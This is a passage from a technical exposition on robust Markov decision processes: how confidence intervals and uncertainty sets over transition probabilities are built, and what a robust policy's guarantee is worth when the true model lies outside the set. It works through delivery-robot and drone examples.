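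A sharper statistical method doesn't help either. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any average of independent numbers between 0 and 1, so it is loose for a probability this close to 1. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution. For 950 successes in 1,000 trips, it is about [0.935, 0.963], a third as wide as Hoeffding's interval, and it already excludes 0.80 after 60 trips.

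### What the confidence level takes for granted

The 95 percent accounts only for random sampling error. It rests on at least three assumptions that the formula cannot check, because its only inputs are the number of trips and the number of successes. A log with 50 failures scattered at random gives the same interval as one with all 50 in the last week.

The samples have to be independent. With the weather pattern from the previous section, where a wet floor usually stays wet, 1,000 trips give about as much information about the long-run success rate as 625 independent ones. The Hoeffding interval is wide enough that it would still contain the long-run rate in at least 95 percent of such logs, but the Clopper-Pearson interval would contain it in only about 90 percent.

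Conditions also have to stay the same, both while the log grows and afterwards. This is the assumption that fails in the wet season.

The state has to contain everything that affects what happens next. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) assumes only that each recorded next state follows the true probabilities for the recorded state and action, and makes no assumption about which policy produced the log. That is reasonable if the state is complete, but the merged floor has no such fixed probabilities, and the logging policy matters a great deal. Suppose a caretaker sent the robot the long way round whenever he saw a puddle. The short route's log then contains only dry trips, 98 percent of them successful. After 10,000 of these trips, the interval for the success rate is [0.966, 0.994], which excludes even the average of 0.95 that the robot would achieve in ordinary weather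 without the caretaker.

An engineer can test these assumptions separately, for example by comparing success rates between months or checking whether failures come in runs. Collecting more trips of the same kind and recomputing the interval does not test them.

### From one transition to a whole model

A planner needs sets for every state and action, and most actions have more than two possible results. For an action with $S$ possible next states, Weissman and colleagues published a bound in 2003 on the L1 distance between the estimated distribution and the true one. Petrik and Russel give a short proof of a slightly coarser version. The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any event, where an event is a set of next states. Leaving out the empty set and the set of all states, there are $2^S - 2$ events. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error for each, and the chance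 that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of their separate chances. (This last step is called the union bound.) The result is

$$\Pr\big(\|\hat p - p\|_1 \ge \psi\big) \le (2^S - 2)\,e^{-n\psi^2/2}.$$

With two possible results there are two events, and the bound reduces to the Hoeffding interval.

The union bound also extends the guarantee to the whole model. If a model has $S$ states and $A$ actions, there are $SA$ distributions to cover. Allowing each a failure probability of $\delta/(SA)$ keeps the total at $\delta$, and the usual radius for a pair with $n_{s,a}$ recorded transitions is

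$$\psi_{s,a} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n_{s,a}} \ln \frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

For a model with 20 states, two actions and 1,000 recorded transitions for each of the 40 state-action pairs, the L1 radius at 95 percent confidence is 0.203, or 0.101 in total variation distance. A set this large can give a weak guarantee over a long horizon. If a policy earns 1 at every step in the nominal model, its value at $\gamma = 0.95$ is 20. But if the model also contains a state after which the policy earns nothing, the worst-case model in the set moves the process there with probability 0.101 at each step, and the guaranteed value falls to about 6.8. Reducing the total variation radius to 0.01 would take about 103,000 transitions per pair, or 4.1 million in total.

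Most of the radius comes from the term $2^S$. For a single pair the radius would still be 0.092, so covering all 40 pairs increases it by only a tenth. Because the number of events doubles with each additional state, the number of transitions needed per pair grows in proportion to $S$, and the total number needed grows roughly with $S^2$.

One way to shrink the set is to count only the next states that can occur. In their experiments, Petrik and Russel improved the Hoeffding sets by treating every transition missing from the log as impossible. This is risky when failures are rare. The machine from the simulation lemma example breaks down with probability 0.01 per step, so it has a 37 percent chance of running for 100 steps without a breakdown. If the log covered only those 100 steps, no kernel in the set would allow a breakdown.

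### Covering values instead of kernels

So far the set has had to contain the true kernel. Petrik and Russel argue that this is more than the guarantee needs. Let $\underline V^{\pi}$ be the robust value function of the policy $\pi$ that the planner computes. Then it is enough that, in every state $s$ and for the action $a$ that the policy takes there,

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\underline V^{\pi}(s') \;\le\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\underline V^{\pi}(s').$$

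In words, the worst average in the set must be no higher than the true average, for this one value function.

To prove this, suppose the robust value exceeds the true value in some state, and let $D > 0$ be the largest such excess. By the condition, the robust value of a state is at most its reward plus $\gamma$ times the true average of $\underline V^{\pi}$ over the next states. Its true value is the same reward plus $\gamma$ times the true average of $V^{\pi}$. The excess in any state is therefore at most $\gamma$ times the true average excess over the next states, so $D \le \gamma D$, which is impossible for a positive $D$.

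A confidence region meets the condition for every possible value function, which makes the planner more cautious than it needs to be for any single one. Suppose an action leads to one of 20 next states with equal probability, ten of them worth 0 and ten worth 1, and the log contains 1,000 transitions. The estimated average value is too high by more than 0.026 in about 5 percent of such logs. But the estimated distribution is typically off by 0.055 in total variation distance, because small errors in all 20 probabilities add up. A ball that contains the true distribution has to be at least that large, and the bound above makes its radius 0.092. The worst case in the ball moves that much probability from states worth 1 to states worth 0, although the actual errors mostly cancel. If the estimate is right, the ball guarantees an average of 0.41, while a bound on the average itself would guarantee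 0.47.

Petrik and Russel use this in a Bayesian method. The planner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over kernels chosen before seeing data, and updates it with the log to obtain a posterior. A simple Bayesian set is the smallest L1 ball centred on the posterior mean that contains a share $1 - \delta/(SA)$ of the posterior. This set is still meant to contain the true kernel.

Their main method, RSVF, drops that aim. For a value function $v$, it computes the level $g(v)$ that the true average of $v$ exceeds with posterior probability $1 - \delta/(SA)$. To find it, the planner draws kernels from the posterior, sorts them by their average of $v$ and takes the $\delta/(SA)$ quantile of those averages. A set is safe for $v$ if it contains at least one distribution whose average of $v$ is at or below $g(v)$, so one such distribution is enough for a single value function.

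The complication is that the value function depends on the set, and the set on the value function. RSVF therefore works in a loop:

1. Start with a short list of value functions.
2. For each state and action, use a linear program to find the smallest L1 ball that is safe for every function on the list.
3. Solve the robust MDP with these sets.
4. If the sets are safe for the resulting value function, stop. Otherwise, add the function to the list and go back to step 2.

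The loop may never stop by itself, so the planner can set a limit and use the simple Bayesian sets wherever the test still fails.

In a test with a single action and five next states worth 1 to 5, Petrik and Russel built sets from 200 simulated logs of each size. At 95 percent confidence, a bound without slack should fail in about 5 percent of cases. The Hoeffding and simple Bayesian sets never failed, so they were wider than necessary, while RSVF failed at the intended 5 percent rate. On full MDPs, RSVF again gave the tightest guarantees but never failed, so it was still too cautious. An earlier version of the work, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), reports bounds tighter than the simple Bayesian ones by almost a factor of 2 in an invasive species control problem. Petrik and Russel attribute the remaining slack to the union bound, the approximate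 construction of the sets, and the worst case being chosen separately for each state and action.

The bound holds only for the computed policy, so an operator can't reuse the set to evaluate a different one. It also holds with the stated probability only if the prior is reasonable. The single-action test didn't check the effect of a poor prior, because it drew its true probabilities from the same prior that the method used. For the robot, the posterior after 950 successes in 1,000 trips is concentrated around 0.95 whether the planner's method covers values or kernels, because both kinds of method use the same log.

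A planner can also change the shape of the confidence region. In *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019) weight each next state's error by how far its value lies from the middle of the range. This makes the set narrow for the best and worst states, where errors can lower the return most, and wide for the ones in between. They tested this on RiverSwim, a standard problem in which an agent tries to swim upstream to a large reward, with 100 samples per state and action. At 95 percent confidence, weighting raised the guaranteed return from 2,278 to 21,591 for the Bayesian L1 set and from 490 to 655 for the L1 Hoeffding set.

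### Factored models

Another way to tighten a set is to give the planner information about how the environment works. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) does this for factored MDPs, in which a state is a list of components and each component's next value depends on only a few of the others. Given the current state and action, the components change independently.

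Their standard example is a network of machines, each either running or broken, in which a machine's chance of failing depends on whether its neighbours are running. Suppose ten machines form a ring. An ordinary model has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states and, for each action, about a million transition probabilities. The factored model needs one probability for each combination of a machine's own state and its two neighbours' states, which makes eight cases per machine and 80 probabilities in all. The planner therefore divides $\delta$ among far fewer estimates. The larger benefit is that each estimate uses more data. Every step provides an observation for each of the ten machines, so 1,000 steps give an average of 125 observations for each of a machine's eight cases, compared with about one visit per state in the ordinary model.

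To plan, the solver must combine the components' sets, which can make the combined set larger than necessary. Suppose one component's probability $p$ lies in [0.2, 0.6] and another's $q$ in [0.1, 0.3]. The obvious method multiplies the ends of the intervals, so the probability that both events occur lies between 0.02 and 0.18. The resulting set includes a distribution in which both occur with probability 0.18 and neither with probability 0.44. But 0.18 requires $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.3$, which makes the probability of neither $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$. Schnitzer and colleagues exclude many such impossible combinations with McCormick envelopes, which are linear inequalities that bound each product in terms of its two factors. Across seven benchmark problems, this gave the same robust values as an exact method, to the reported precision. Multiplying interval ends gave values 8 to 36 percent worse.

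In an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, ordinary learning needed a million simulated trajectories to reach a guarantee that factored learning matched with 300,000 using L1 sets, 100,000 using multiplied intervals, and 60,000 using McCormick envelopes. All the sets contained the true model with probability at least 99.99 percent, provided the list of dependencies was right.

### Shared parameters

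In 2026, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker proposed a way to learn from the links between transitions that depend on the same unknown quantity, such as the drone's mass. Their method, in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, assumes that every transition probability is a known formula in a few unknown parameters. It computes an ordinary confidence interval for each distinct formula, then keeps only the parameter values for which every formula falls within its interval.

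The drone's climb and gusty gap show the effect. Between 0.75 and 1.25 kg, its success probability falls linearly from 0.95 to 0.80 in the climb and does the reverse in the gap. Suppose test flights give these intervals:

| | Interval from the flights | Masses that fit | Interval after combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | [0.84, 0.90] | 0.92 to 1.12 kg | [0.86, 0.90] |
| Gap | [0.83, 0.89] | 0.85 to 1.05 kg | [0.85, 0.89] |

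Only masses from 0.92 to 1.05 kg fit both intervals, and this range gives the tighter intervals in the last column. The guarantee for the whole flight rises from $0.84 \times 0.83 = 0.70$ to $0.86 \times 0.85 = 0.73$ without new data. Requiring the mass to be the same in both transitions would raise the guarantee to 0.765, but planning with such coupled sets is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore plan with larger (s,a)-rectangular sets, which keep the guarantee valid.

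They tested the method on six kinds of problem, with 100,000 simulated trajectories each and a confidence level of 99.9 percent. For the policy that is optimal in the true model, they compared the worst and best values that each set allowed. In a Mars rover problem where two unreliable satellite channels affect communication everywhere on the map, the ordinary intervals allowed any success probability from 0 to 0.797. After combining, the range was 0.488 to 0.515. In an aircraft problem, the width of the range fell from 19 to 6 percent of the true value. The ordinary method was a demanding baseline because it already pooled the data of transitions with identical formulas. When each method also chose which data to collect, the parametric sets reached a given guarantee with as few as a tenth as many trajectories.

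### The cost of a wrong structure

These gains all come from ruling out kernels, and a wrong structural assumption can rule out the true one. Suppose two machines in the network each fail with probability 0.01 per step. The factored model assumes they fail independently, so it gives a probability of 0.0001 that both fail in the same step. If a shared power supply causes every failure, the true probability is 0.01. With more data, each machine's estimated failure rate converges to the correct value, but the true kernel stays outside the set. A model that treated the two machines as a single component would have recorded the joint failures.

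Parametric sets offer a partial check on the assumed formulas. If the drone carries its camera during the test flights, its mass is 1.4 kg, and it succeeds in the climb only 75.5 percent of the time if the linear formula still holds. With enough flights, no mass in the permitted range fits the interval, and the set is empty. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that this happens with probability at most $\delta$ when the structure is correct, so an empty set is evidence against the assumed formulas. Their method can then use the ordinary intervals instead, which need no formulas as long as the planner has not pooled any data.

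The check can find only contradictions within the log. If somebody attaches the camera after the last test flight, the set still looks consistent. Pooling can also hide a contradiction. Suppose the designers assume that two corridors have the same success rate, when the true rates are 0.99 and 0.85. With 1,000 trips through each, the pooled estimate is about 0.92 and its Hoeffding interval is [0.89, 0.95], which contains neither rate. The set is not empty, because the designers pooled the data before the check. A separate interval for each corridor would most likely have captured the two true rates.

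## What remains of the guarantee when the truth lies outside the set

Coverage is sufficient for the robust guarantee but not necessary. If the true kernel lies outside the uncertainty set, proofs that assume coverage, such as the one in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015), no longer apply. Nothing then follows about a policy's return, which may still be at least the robust value. The delivery robot's guarantee held when the short route succeeded more often than its interval allowed, and the robust drone controllers stayed safe at masses well beyond the range in their model.

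A policy can also fall short of its guarantee and still be the best one available. If every route gets worse by the same amount, the robot succeeds less often than guaranteed, but no other route would have been better.

### A weaker promise near the set

Some of the guarantee survives if the truth is close to the set. Suppose that some kernel $Q$ in the set is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the true kernel $P$ at every state and action. The policy's value under $Q$ is at least its robust value, because the robust value is the minimum over the set. With rewards between 0 and 1, the simulation lemma limits the difference between the policy's values under $Q$ and $P$. Together these give

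$$V^{\pi}_P(s_0) \;\ge\; V^{\pi}_Q(s_0) - \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} \;\ge\; \underline V^{\pi}(s_0) - \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

When $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the ordinary guarantee. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the truth's distance from the set. Lobel and Parr's tighter bound can replace the simulation lemma in the same argument.

In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the planner can look for the distribution nearest the truth separately for each state and action. In a coupled set, a single kernel has to be close to the truth at every state and action, so one value for the drone's mass must nearly fit both the climb and the gap.

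If the planner knew $\varepsilon$, it could widen the set by that amount and restore coverage. The robust value over the wider set would be at least as high as the bound above, since every kernel in the wider set is within $\varepsilon$ of one in the original. The bound is more useful for finding how large the error can be before the policy might fall short of a required value. Suppose $\gamma = 0.95$, the robust value is 15 out of a possible 20, and the owner needs at least 12. By Lobel and Parr's bound, the policy still achieves at least 12 if the truth is no more than 0.0093 outside the set. The owner then has to judge whether an error of nearly one percentage point per step is plausible.

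### Evidence about the distance

That judgement is difficult because measuring the distance requires knowing the truth, and a planner who knew the truth would have put it in the set. In *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025) plan with a simulator they assume is within a total variation distance $\rho$ of reality at every state and action. They write that $\rho$ can come from statistical confidence intervals or domain knowledge, and that the robust value then protects against a misspecified transition model. But this protection covers only errors of up to $\rho$. Confidence intervals account only for sampling error, as the robot's wet season showed, and experts can allow only for what they have thought of.

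*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) bounds the loss of a robust policy by a sum of separate terms for the estimation error, the radius of the uncertainty set, and the distance between the true distribution and the reference distribution that the data estimate. More data of the same kind shrinks only the estimation error, so it does not bring the reference distribution closer to the true one.

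New observations from actual use can help bound the chance of an unforeseen event. If that chance were 0.001 per step, a run of about 3,000 steps without such an event would occur only 5 percent of the time. Such a run therefore shows with 95 percent confidence that the chance is at most 0.001, provided the steps are independent and conditions stay the same. The bound applies only to the states and actions in the run. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the simulation lemma that accounts for this limit. It replaces the largest model error with the average error on the collected data and adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. A robust policy often differs a lot, because it avoids the actions that looked best on average.

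Trial runs must also be long. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, consider an observer who sees one run and has to guess which of two equally likely models produced it. If the models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, their results imply that the observer is right after $k$ steps with a probability of at most

$$\frac12 + \frac12\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^k\big].$$

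For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is 55 percent after 100 steps, barely better than a coin toss, and 82 percent after 1,000 steps. A short trial can therefore look normal even if the error would ruin a long deployment.

### Four ways for the truth to lie outside

How much the bound is worth depends on what went wrong.

**A parameter just past its range.** With the camera, the drone weighs 1.4 kg instead of at most 1.25 kg. If the success probabilities keep changing linearly with mass, it completes the climb with probability 0.755 and the gap with probability 0.995, each 0.045 away from its value at 1.25 kg. The coupled guarantee for the whole flight was 0.76. Two steps with this error can lower it by at most $1 - 0.955^2 = 0.088$, so the drone still succeeds with probability at least 0.67. Its actual success probability is $0.755 \times 0.995 = 0.751$, less than one percentage point below the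 coupled guarantee. The lower guarantee of 0.64, which came from treating climb and gap separately, still holds.

The operator can measure this error by weighing the drone. But a small excess in weight means a small distance only if the dynamics change gradually with weight. If the motors cannot lift more than 1.3 kg, the climb always fails above that weight, and the distance jumps to 0.80.

**A next state missing from the model.** Suppose the robot gets stuck behind the locked fire door with probability 0.01, but the model has no state for this. The planner can add a single state for all unforeseen outcomes and give it probability zero in every kernel. The total variation distance is then defined, and it equals 0.01 if the rest of the model is right.

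The bound also assumes that the new state is no worse than the lowest value on the reward scale. If values run from 0 to 20 and an accident is worth −200, moving 0.01 of the probability to the accident can reduce the expected value by 2.2 in one step instead of 0.2. Until an accident happens, the operator can only bound its probability by counting the steps without one.

A model can include this kind of failure in advance. Shazman and colleagues assume a fail state that earns nothing and that the agent can never leave. They need this state to simplify the computation, but it also means the worst case always sends a share $\rho$ of the probability to permanent failure. Their set therefore covers unforeseen events as long as these and all other errors together move no more than $\rho$ of the probability per step.

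**A hidden variable.** When the floor's condition is hidden, no single kernel over the model's states describes the process, so the distance between the true kernel and the set is undefined. The planner can instead define $\varepsilon$ as the largest distance, over all possible histories, between the distribution of the next state given the history and the set for the current state and action. The bound then still holds for an (s,a)-rectangular set, because letting the choice of distribution from the set depend on the history does not lower the robust value, and the proof of the simulation lemma works unchanged with whole histories as states.

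With the weather pattern used earlier, 1,000 trips gave the short route an interval of [0.907, 0.993], which contains the long-run success rate of 0.95. But after one failure, the chance of success on the next trip is 0.882, which is 0.025 below the interval, and after two failures it is 0.061 below. It never falls more than 0.067 below, however many failures come in a row, because a wet floor has some chance of drying before the next trip. An engineer who compares only overall averages will miss these drops. The number of histories doubles with each trip, so the engineer cannot check them all, but can easily check the trips that follow a failure.

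**Dynamics that drift or react.** A worn joint changes the kernel gradually. If the truth is $\varepsilon_t$ away from an (s,a)-rectangular set at step $t$, the same proof gives a loss of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t+1}\varepsilon_t,$$

so late errors count for less. At $\gamma = 0.95$, an error that grows by 0.0001 per step, and so reaches 0.01 after 100 steps, costs at most 0.72 out of 20. A constant error of 0.01 could cost 3.8 by the same method. The operator can measure today's distance but has to extrapolate to get next year's.

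Reactions to the policy are harder to handle because they make the kernel depend on the policy. Suppose people make way for a robot until they learn that it always stops for them, and then walk straight in front of it. Measurements from before the deployment describe people who had never met the robot. The guarantee still holds if every response stays inside an (s,a)-rectangular set, but the operator can check this only by running the new policy or by knowing how people will respond.

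| Failure | Is the distance to the set defined? | Is it small? | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter past its range | Yes | If the dynamics change gradually | Usually, by measuring the parameter |
| Next state ruled out | Yes, in total variation, once the model has a state for it | If the event is rare | Only an upper limit until the event occurs |
| Hidden variable | Only history by history | If the history gives little information about the variable | For short histories |
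| Drift | Yes, at each step | At first | For the present, not the future |
| Reaction | Yes, separately for each policy | Unknown in advance | Only with the new policy in use |

### Promises of permanent safety

These results are less severe than they would be without discounting, which gives little weight to distant failures. Safety requirements are usually not discounted. The system must stay in a safe region at every step, and a single exit permanently violates the requirement.

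Bian and Abate show that a one-step error of $\varepsilon$ changes the probability of any property over $k$ steps by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$, and that no smaller bound holds in general. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), on simulated environments for machine-learning agents, uses the simpler bound $k\varepsilon$, capped at 1, for the difference between the state distributions after $k$ steps. The two bounds are close for short runs. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, the simpler bound reaches 1 and is useless, while Bian and Abate's is 0.63. If the model certifies safety with probability 1, the true probability is therefore at least 0.37. It equals this minimum if the system has an unmodelled 0.001 chance of failing at each step.

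| Unmodelled chance of failure per step | Safe for 100 steps | Safe for 1,000 steps | Safe for 10,000 steps | Safe forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0 |

Total reward over the same period is less sensitive to model error. Under Lobel and Parr's bound for a fixed number of steps without discounting, a machine that earns 1 at each of 1,000 steps in the model still earns at least 632 on average in the real environment if the error is 0.001. Reward earned before a breakdown still counts towards the total, whereas a breakdown at any step violates a safety requirement.

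The last column of the table follows from an argument by Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*. They take a process that can stay in a safe region forever and change its kernel slightly. With probability $1-\delta$ the process moves as before, and with probability $\delta$ it draws its next state from a fixed distribution that puts some weight outside the region. The one-step error shrinks to zero with $\delta$. But for every positive $\delta$, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting point, even where it was 1 before the change. The error in this probability can therefore be as large as 1, however small the model error is. This cannot happen for a discounted return, because the bound on its error goes to zero with $\varepsilon$.

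The argument depends on a chance of failure that doesn't fade over time. If the chance of failure starts at 0.001 per step and falls by 1 percent each step, the chances add up to only 0.1, and the system stays safe forever with a probability of about 0.90. But few physical systems become safer without limit as they age.

Methods for robust planning often hide the problem by requiring all kernels in the set to share the same possible transitions, as Suilen and colleagues note. If no transition leads out of the safe region in the nominal model, then none does under any other kernel in the set. The robust probability of permanent safety is then 1, however wide the intervals are. Without the requirement, the result can be the opposite extreme. If the set allows an exit with probability 0.001 in every state, the robust probability of permanent safety is zero for every policy. A planner can avoid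 both extremes by guaranteeing safety for a limited time. With this exit, the robust probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is about 0.37. According to *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023), control engineers usually state the probability of staying within bounds for a finite number of steps for a similar reason, since it is often impossible to keep a random system within bounds for all time.

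Even a limited guarantee needs a lot of evidence. Guaranteeing safety over $k$ steps with probability 0.99 requires the unmodelled chance of failure per step to be at most about $0.01/k$. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about $300k$ steps without failure. For a robot that takes one step per second, a one-day guarantee would require about 300 days of operation without failure under the same conditions.

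An engineer who knows the limits of what can happen can prove permanent safety. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) study systems with known, continuous dynamics and independent disturbances that can take any value in a known, bounded range, with unknown probabilities. Their method centers on the robust invariant set, a region that the system cannot leave once inside, whatever disturbances occur. They prove that a bounded and closed safe region contains such a set if and only if the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from at least one starting point.

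Suppose that at each step a controller halves a drone's sideways distance from the middle of a corridor, and a gust then shifts the drone up to 1 metre either way. The drone is safe within 2 metres of the middle. From the edge of this region, one step leaves it at most $0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2$ metres from the middle, so the whole safe region is a robust invariant set and the drone never leaves. If gusts can reach 1.1 metres, halving the distance offsets the strongest gust only when the drone is at least 2.2 metres from the middle. An invariant set must therefore extend at least that far, so none fits inside the safe region. By the theorem, the probability of permanent safety falls from 1 to 0 at every starting point, however rare the gusts above 1 metre are. If the safe region extended 2.5 metres to each side, the drone would stay safe in gusts of up to 1.25 metres.

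The invariant set depends on the range of the gusts, not their probabilities. Wu and colleagues therefore use disturbance samples to bound the probability that the system reaches the invariant set within a fixed number of steps without first leaving the safe region. They point out that a finite data set constrains only finitely many disturbances, so results for a fixed horizon don't automatically extend to all time. Once the system enters the invariant set, their guarantee depends on the assumed dynamics and range of disturbances, and a single gust beyond that range can void it.

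### Ice on both routes

The delivery robot's planner allowed for wet floors but not for ice. Suppose the long route includes an outdoor ramp, and ice lowers the success rate to 0.50 on that route and 0.60 on the short one.

| Route | Interval in the model | Success on ice | Distance outside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | [0.80, 0.98] | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Long | [0.88, 0.92] | 0.50 | 0.38 |

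The robust planner takes the long route and guarantees a success rate of at least 0.88, but on ice the robot succeeds on only half of its trips. The short route would have done better by ten percentage points, and a planner using the original averages of 0.95 for the short route and 0.90 for the long one would have chosen it. For a single trip, the distance-to-set bound is the guaranteed rate minus the distance, $0.88 - 0.38 = 0.50$, which is exact, but nobody could have computed it before the first icy day.

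The severity of the failure depends on how often ice occurs. If a share $q$ of trips is icy and the long route otherwise succeeds 90 percent of the time, its overall success rate is $0.90 - 0.40q$. Its long-run average therefore meets the promised 0.88 as long as no more than one trip in twenty is icy. In an otherwise wet season, the long route remains the better choice until half of all trips are icy.

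### Does robustness carry over?

One argument for robust planning is that a policy prepared for many variations will also cope with variations nobody listed. Gotoh and colleagues' analysis of single decisions gives this some support, because it showed that worst-case planning favours decisions that are less sensitive to model errors. Low sensitivity does not end abruptly at the edge of the set.

The promise survives if the true errors do no more harm than the errors the planner guarded against. By the condition from Petrik and Russell, only the average of the robust values over the next states matters, so the true distribution itself may lie far outside the set. In the earlier example with three next states worth 0, 5 and 10, the intervals were [0.1, 0.4], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.6], and the worst average was 4.5:

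| True probabilities of the states worth 0, 5 and 10 | Distance to the set | True average | Does the bound of 4.5 hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0, 0.55 | 0.20 | 5.5 | Yes |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.05 | 4.25 | No |

The first distribution is four times as far from the set as the second, and it gives the worst state more probability than its interval allows. It is harmless because it also moves probability from the middle state to the best one. The second takes probability only from the best state, and the worst case in the set already takes as much from that state as the set allows.

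Even when the guarantee fails, the robust plan may still be the better choice. In the example with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1 percent chance of failure per step, the robust planner chose an early reward of 0.5 per step over a reward of 1 per step that began after 60 steps. Suppose the true chance of failure is 2 percent, twice what the set allows. The early plan is then worth about 17 instead of the guaranteed 25, but the late plan is worth only about 5. The early plan remains better because the error, though larger than the set allows, is in the direction the plan was chosen to protect against.

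On ice the error takes a different direction. Let $d(\pi) = \underline V^{\pi} - V^{\pi}$ be the amount by which a policy falls short of its robust value, let $\pi_R$ be the robust planner's choice and $\pi^*$ the policy that is best in reality. Since $\pi_R$ has the highest robust value,

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi_R} \;\le\; d(\pi_R) - d(\pi^*).$$

The chosen policy can therefore be worse than the best one only if it falls short of its robust value by more than the best one does. The long route falls short by 0.38 and the short route by 0.20, a difference of 0.18. The long route's robust value was 0.08 higher, so the actual loss from choosing it is 0.10.

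Robust planning favours policies whose uncertainty the set understates, much as ordinary planning favours policies whose value the model overstates. The long route's interval was narrow because its designer had allowed only for estimation error; nobody had studied the ramp in winter. The planner could not distinguish this interval from one that was narrow because the risks had been studied, so it moved every trip onto the route with the unexamined risk.

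Adding the same safety margin to both routes would not have changed the planner's choice, because subtracting the same amount from both worst cases does not change their order. A margin of 0.38 would have corrected the guarantee to 0.50, but the planner would still have taken the long route. To choose the short route, it would have needed a wider margin for the long route than for the short one, which requires some reason to suspect a problem with the ramp.

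## Decision rules that allow for a wrong set

A robust planner ranks plans by their worst case inside the uncertainty set and ignores how fast they get worse beyond it. The distance-to-set bound in the previous section does cover kernels outside the set, but it takes the loss per unit of distance from the simulation lemma, which gives every plan the same figure. Several decision rules make this loss part of the choice. Most of them look for a plan $\pi$ with a guarantee of the form

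$$V^{\pi}_P(s_0) \ge v - k \cdot \text{dist}(P) \qquad \text{for every kernel } P,$$

where $v$ is a promised level of performance, $\text{dist}(P)$ is the distance of the true kernel from the model or the set, and the slope $k$ is the loss allowed per unit of distance. The rules differ mainly in which of these quantities the user fixes and which the planner optimizes.

### Full performance inside, limited loss outside

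Ben-Tal and colleagues' globalized robust optimization works with two sets. As Li and Xing (2022) describe it in *Globalized Distributionally Robust Optimization Based on Samples*, a requirement must hold in full throughout an inner set. In a larger outer set the decision may violate it, by an amount that the distance from the inner set limits. For a planner with inner set $\mathcal P$ and outer set $\mathcal P^{+}$, this becomes

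$$\max_{\pi,\,v}\ v \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad V^{\pi}_P(s_0) \ge v - k \min_{Q \in \mathcal P} \text{dist}(P,Q) \quad \text{for all } P \in \mathcal P^{+}.$$

The user chooses the two sets, the distance, and the slope $k$. The rule is ordinary robust planning over the outer set when $k = 0$, and over the inner set when $k$ is very large.

In the earlier example, one action has results 0, 5 and 10 (average 6), the other has results 5 and 6 (average 5.5), and probability can move only among each action's own results. If the inner set allows a total variation distance of 0.02, the worst-case averages are 5.8 and 5.48, and a robust planner takes the first action. Suppose the outer set extends to 0.10 and $k = 5$. The first action's worst-case average at the outer edge, 0.08 beyond the inner set, is 5.0, so its promised level can be at most $5.0 + 5 \times 0.08 = 5.4$. The second action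 loses only 1 per unit of distance, less than the 5 the rule permits, so it keeps its level of 5.48 and the planner switches to it. Ordinary robust planning over the whole outer set would also choose the second action, but the promised level would be only 5.4.

Li and Xing apply the idea to outcomes instead of probabilities. They surround the observed data with a core set and subtract a penalty from the loss of any outcome outside it, so remote outcomes count for less than in a plain worst case. This makes sense if such outcomes are rare, as Li and Xing assume.

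*Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic Games* (Ghosh, Sharma and Shukla, 2019) applies the rule to uncertain transition probabilities in a game where an intrusion detection system with little power and memory defends a wireless sensor network against an attacker. An earlier robust version of the game required these probabilities to lie in a given set, and Ghosh and colleagues object that it ignored values even slightly outside the set. Their version lets the players' payoffs degrade in a controlled way for those values, and they prove that an equilibrium exists if each player has finitely many actions.

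### A target in place of a set

Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced and Ruan and colleagues extended to MDPs, needs no uncertainty set. (The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" for settling on a solution that is good enough.) The user names a target $\tau$, and the planner looks for the plan that falls short of it most slowly as the truth moves away from the nominal model $\hat P$. Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, call the smallest workable slope the fragility of a decision. For a policy it is

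$$k_{\tau}(\pi) = \min\big\{\, k \ge 0 \;:\; V^{\pi}_P(s_0) \ge \tau - k\,\text{dist}(P,\hat P)\ \text{ for all } P \,\big\}.$$

The planner chooses the policy with the lowest fragility, and the guarantee is the inequality inside the braces. If a policy misses the target even in the nominal model, no slope is large enough, so its fragility is infinite.

Saday and colleagues argue that people can often name a target more easily than an uncertainty set. Patients with type 1 diabetes choose an insulin dose from their own estimate of the carbohydrates in a meal, and these estimates are often wrong. It is hard to say which distributions of errors are plausible, but doctors already work with a range of safe blood glucose levels. Saday and colleagues add that the guarantee covers the true distribution because it holds for all distributions. But like an uncertainty set, it doesn't cover situations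 that are missing from the model.

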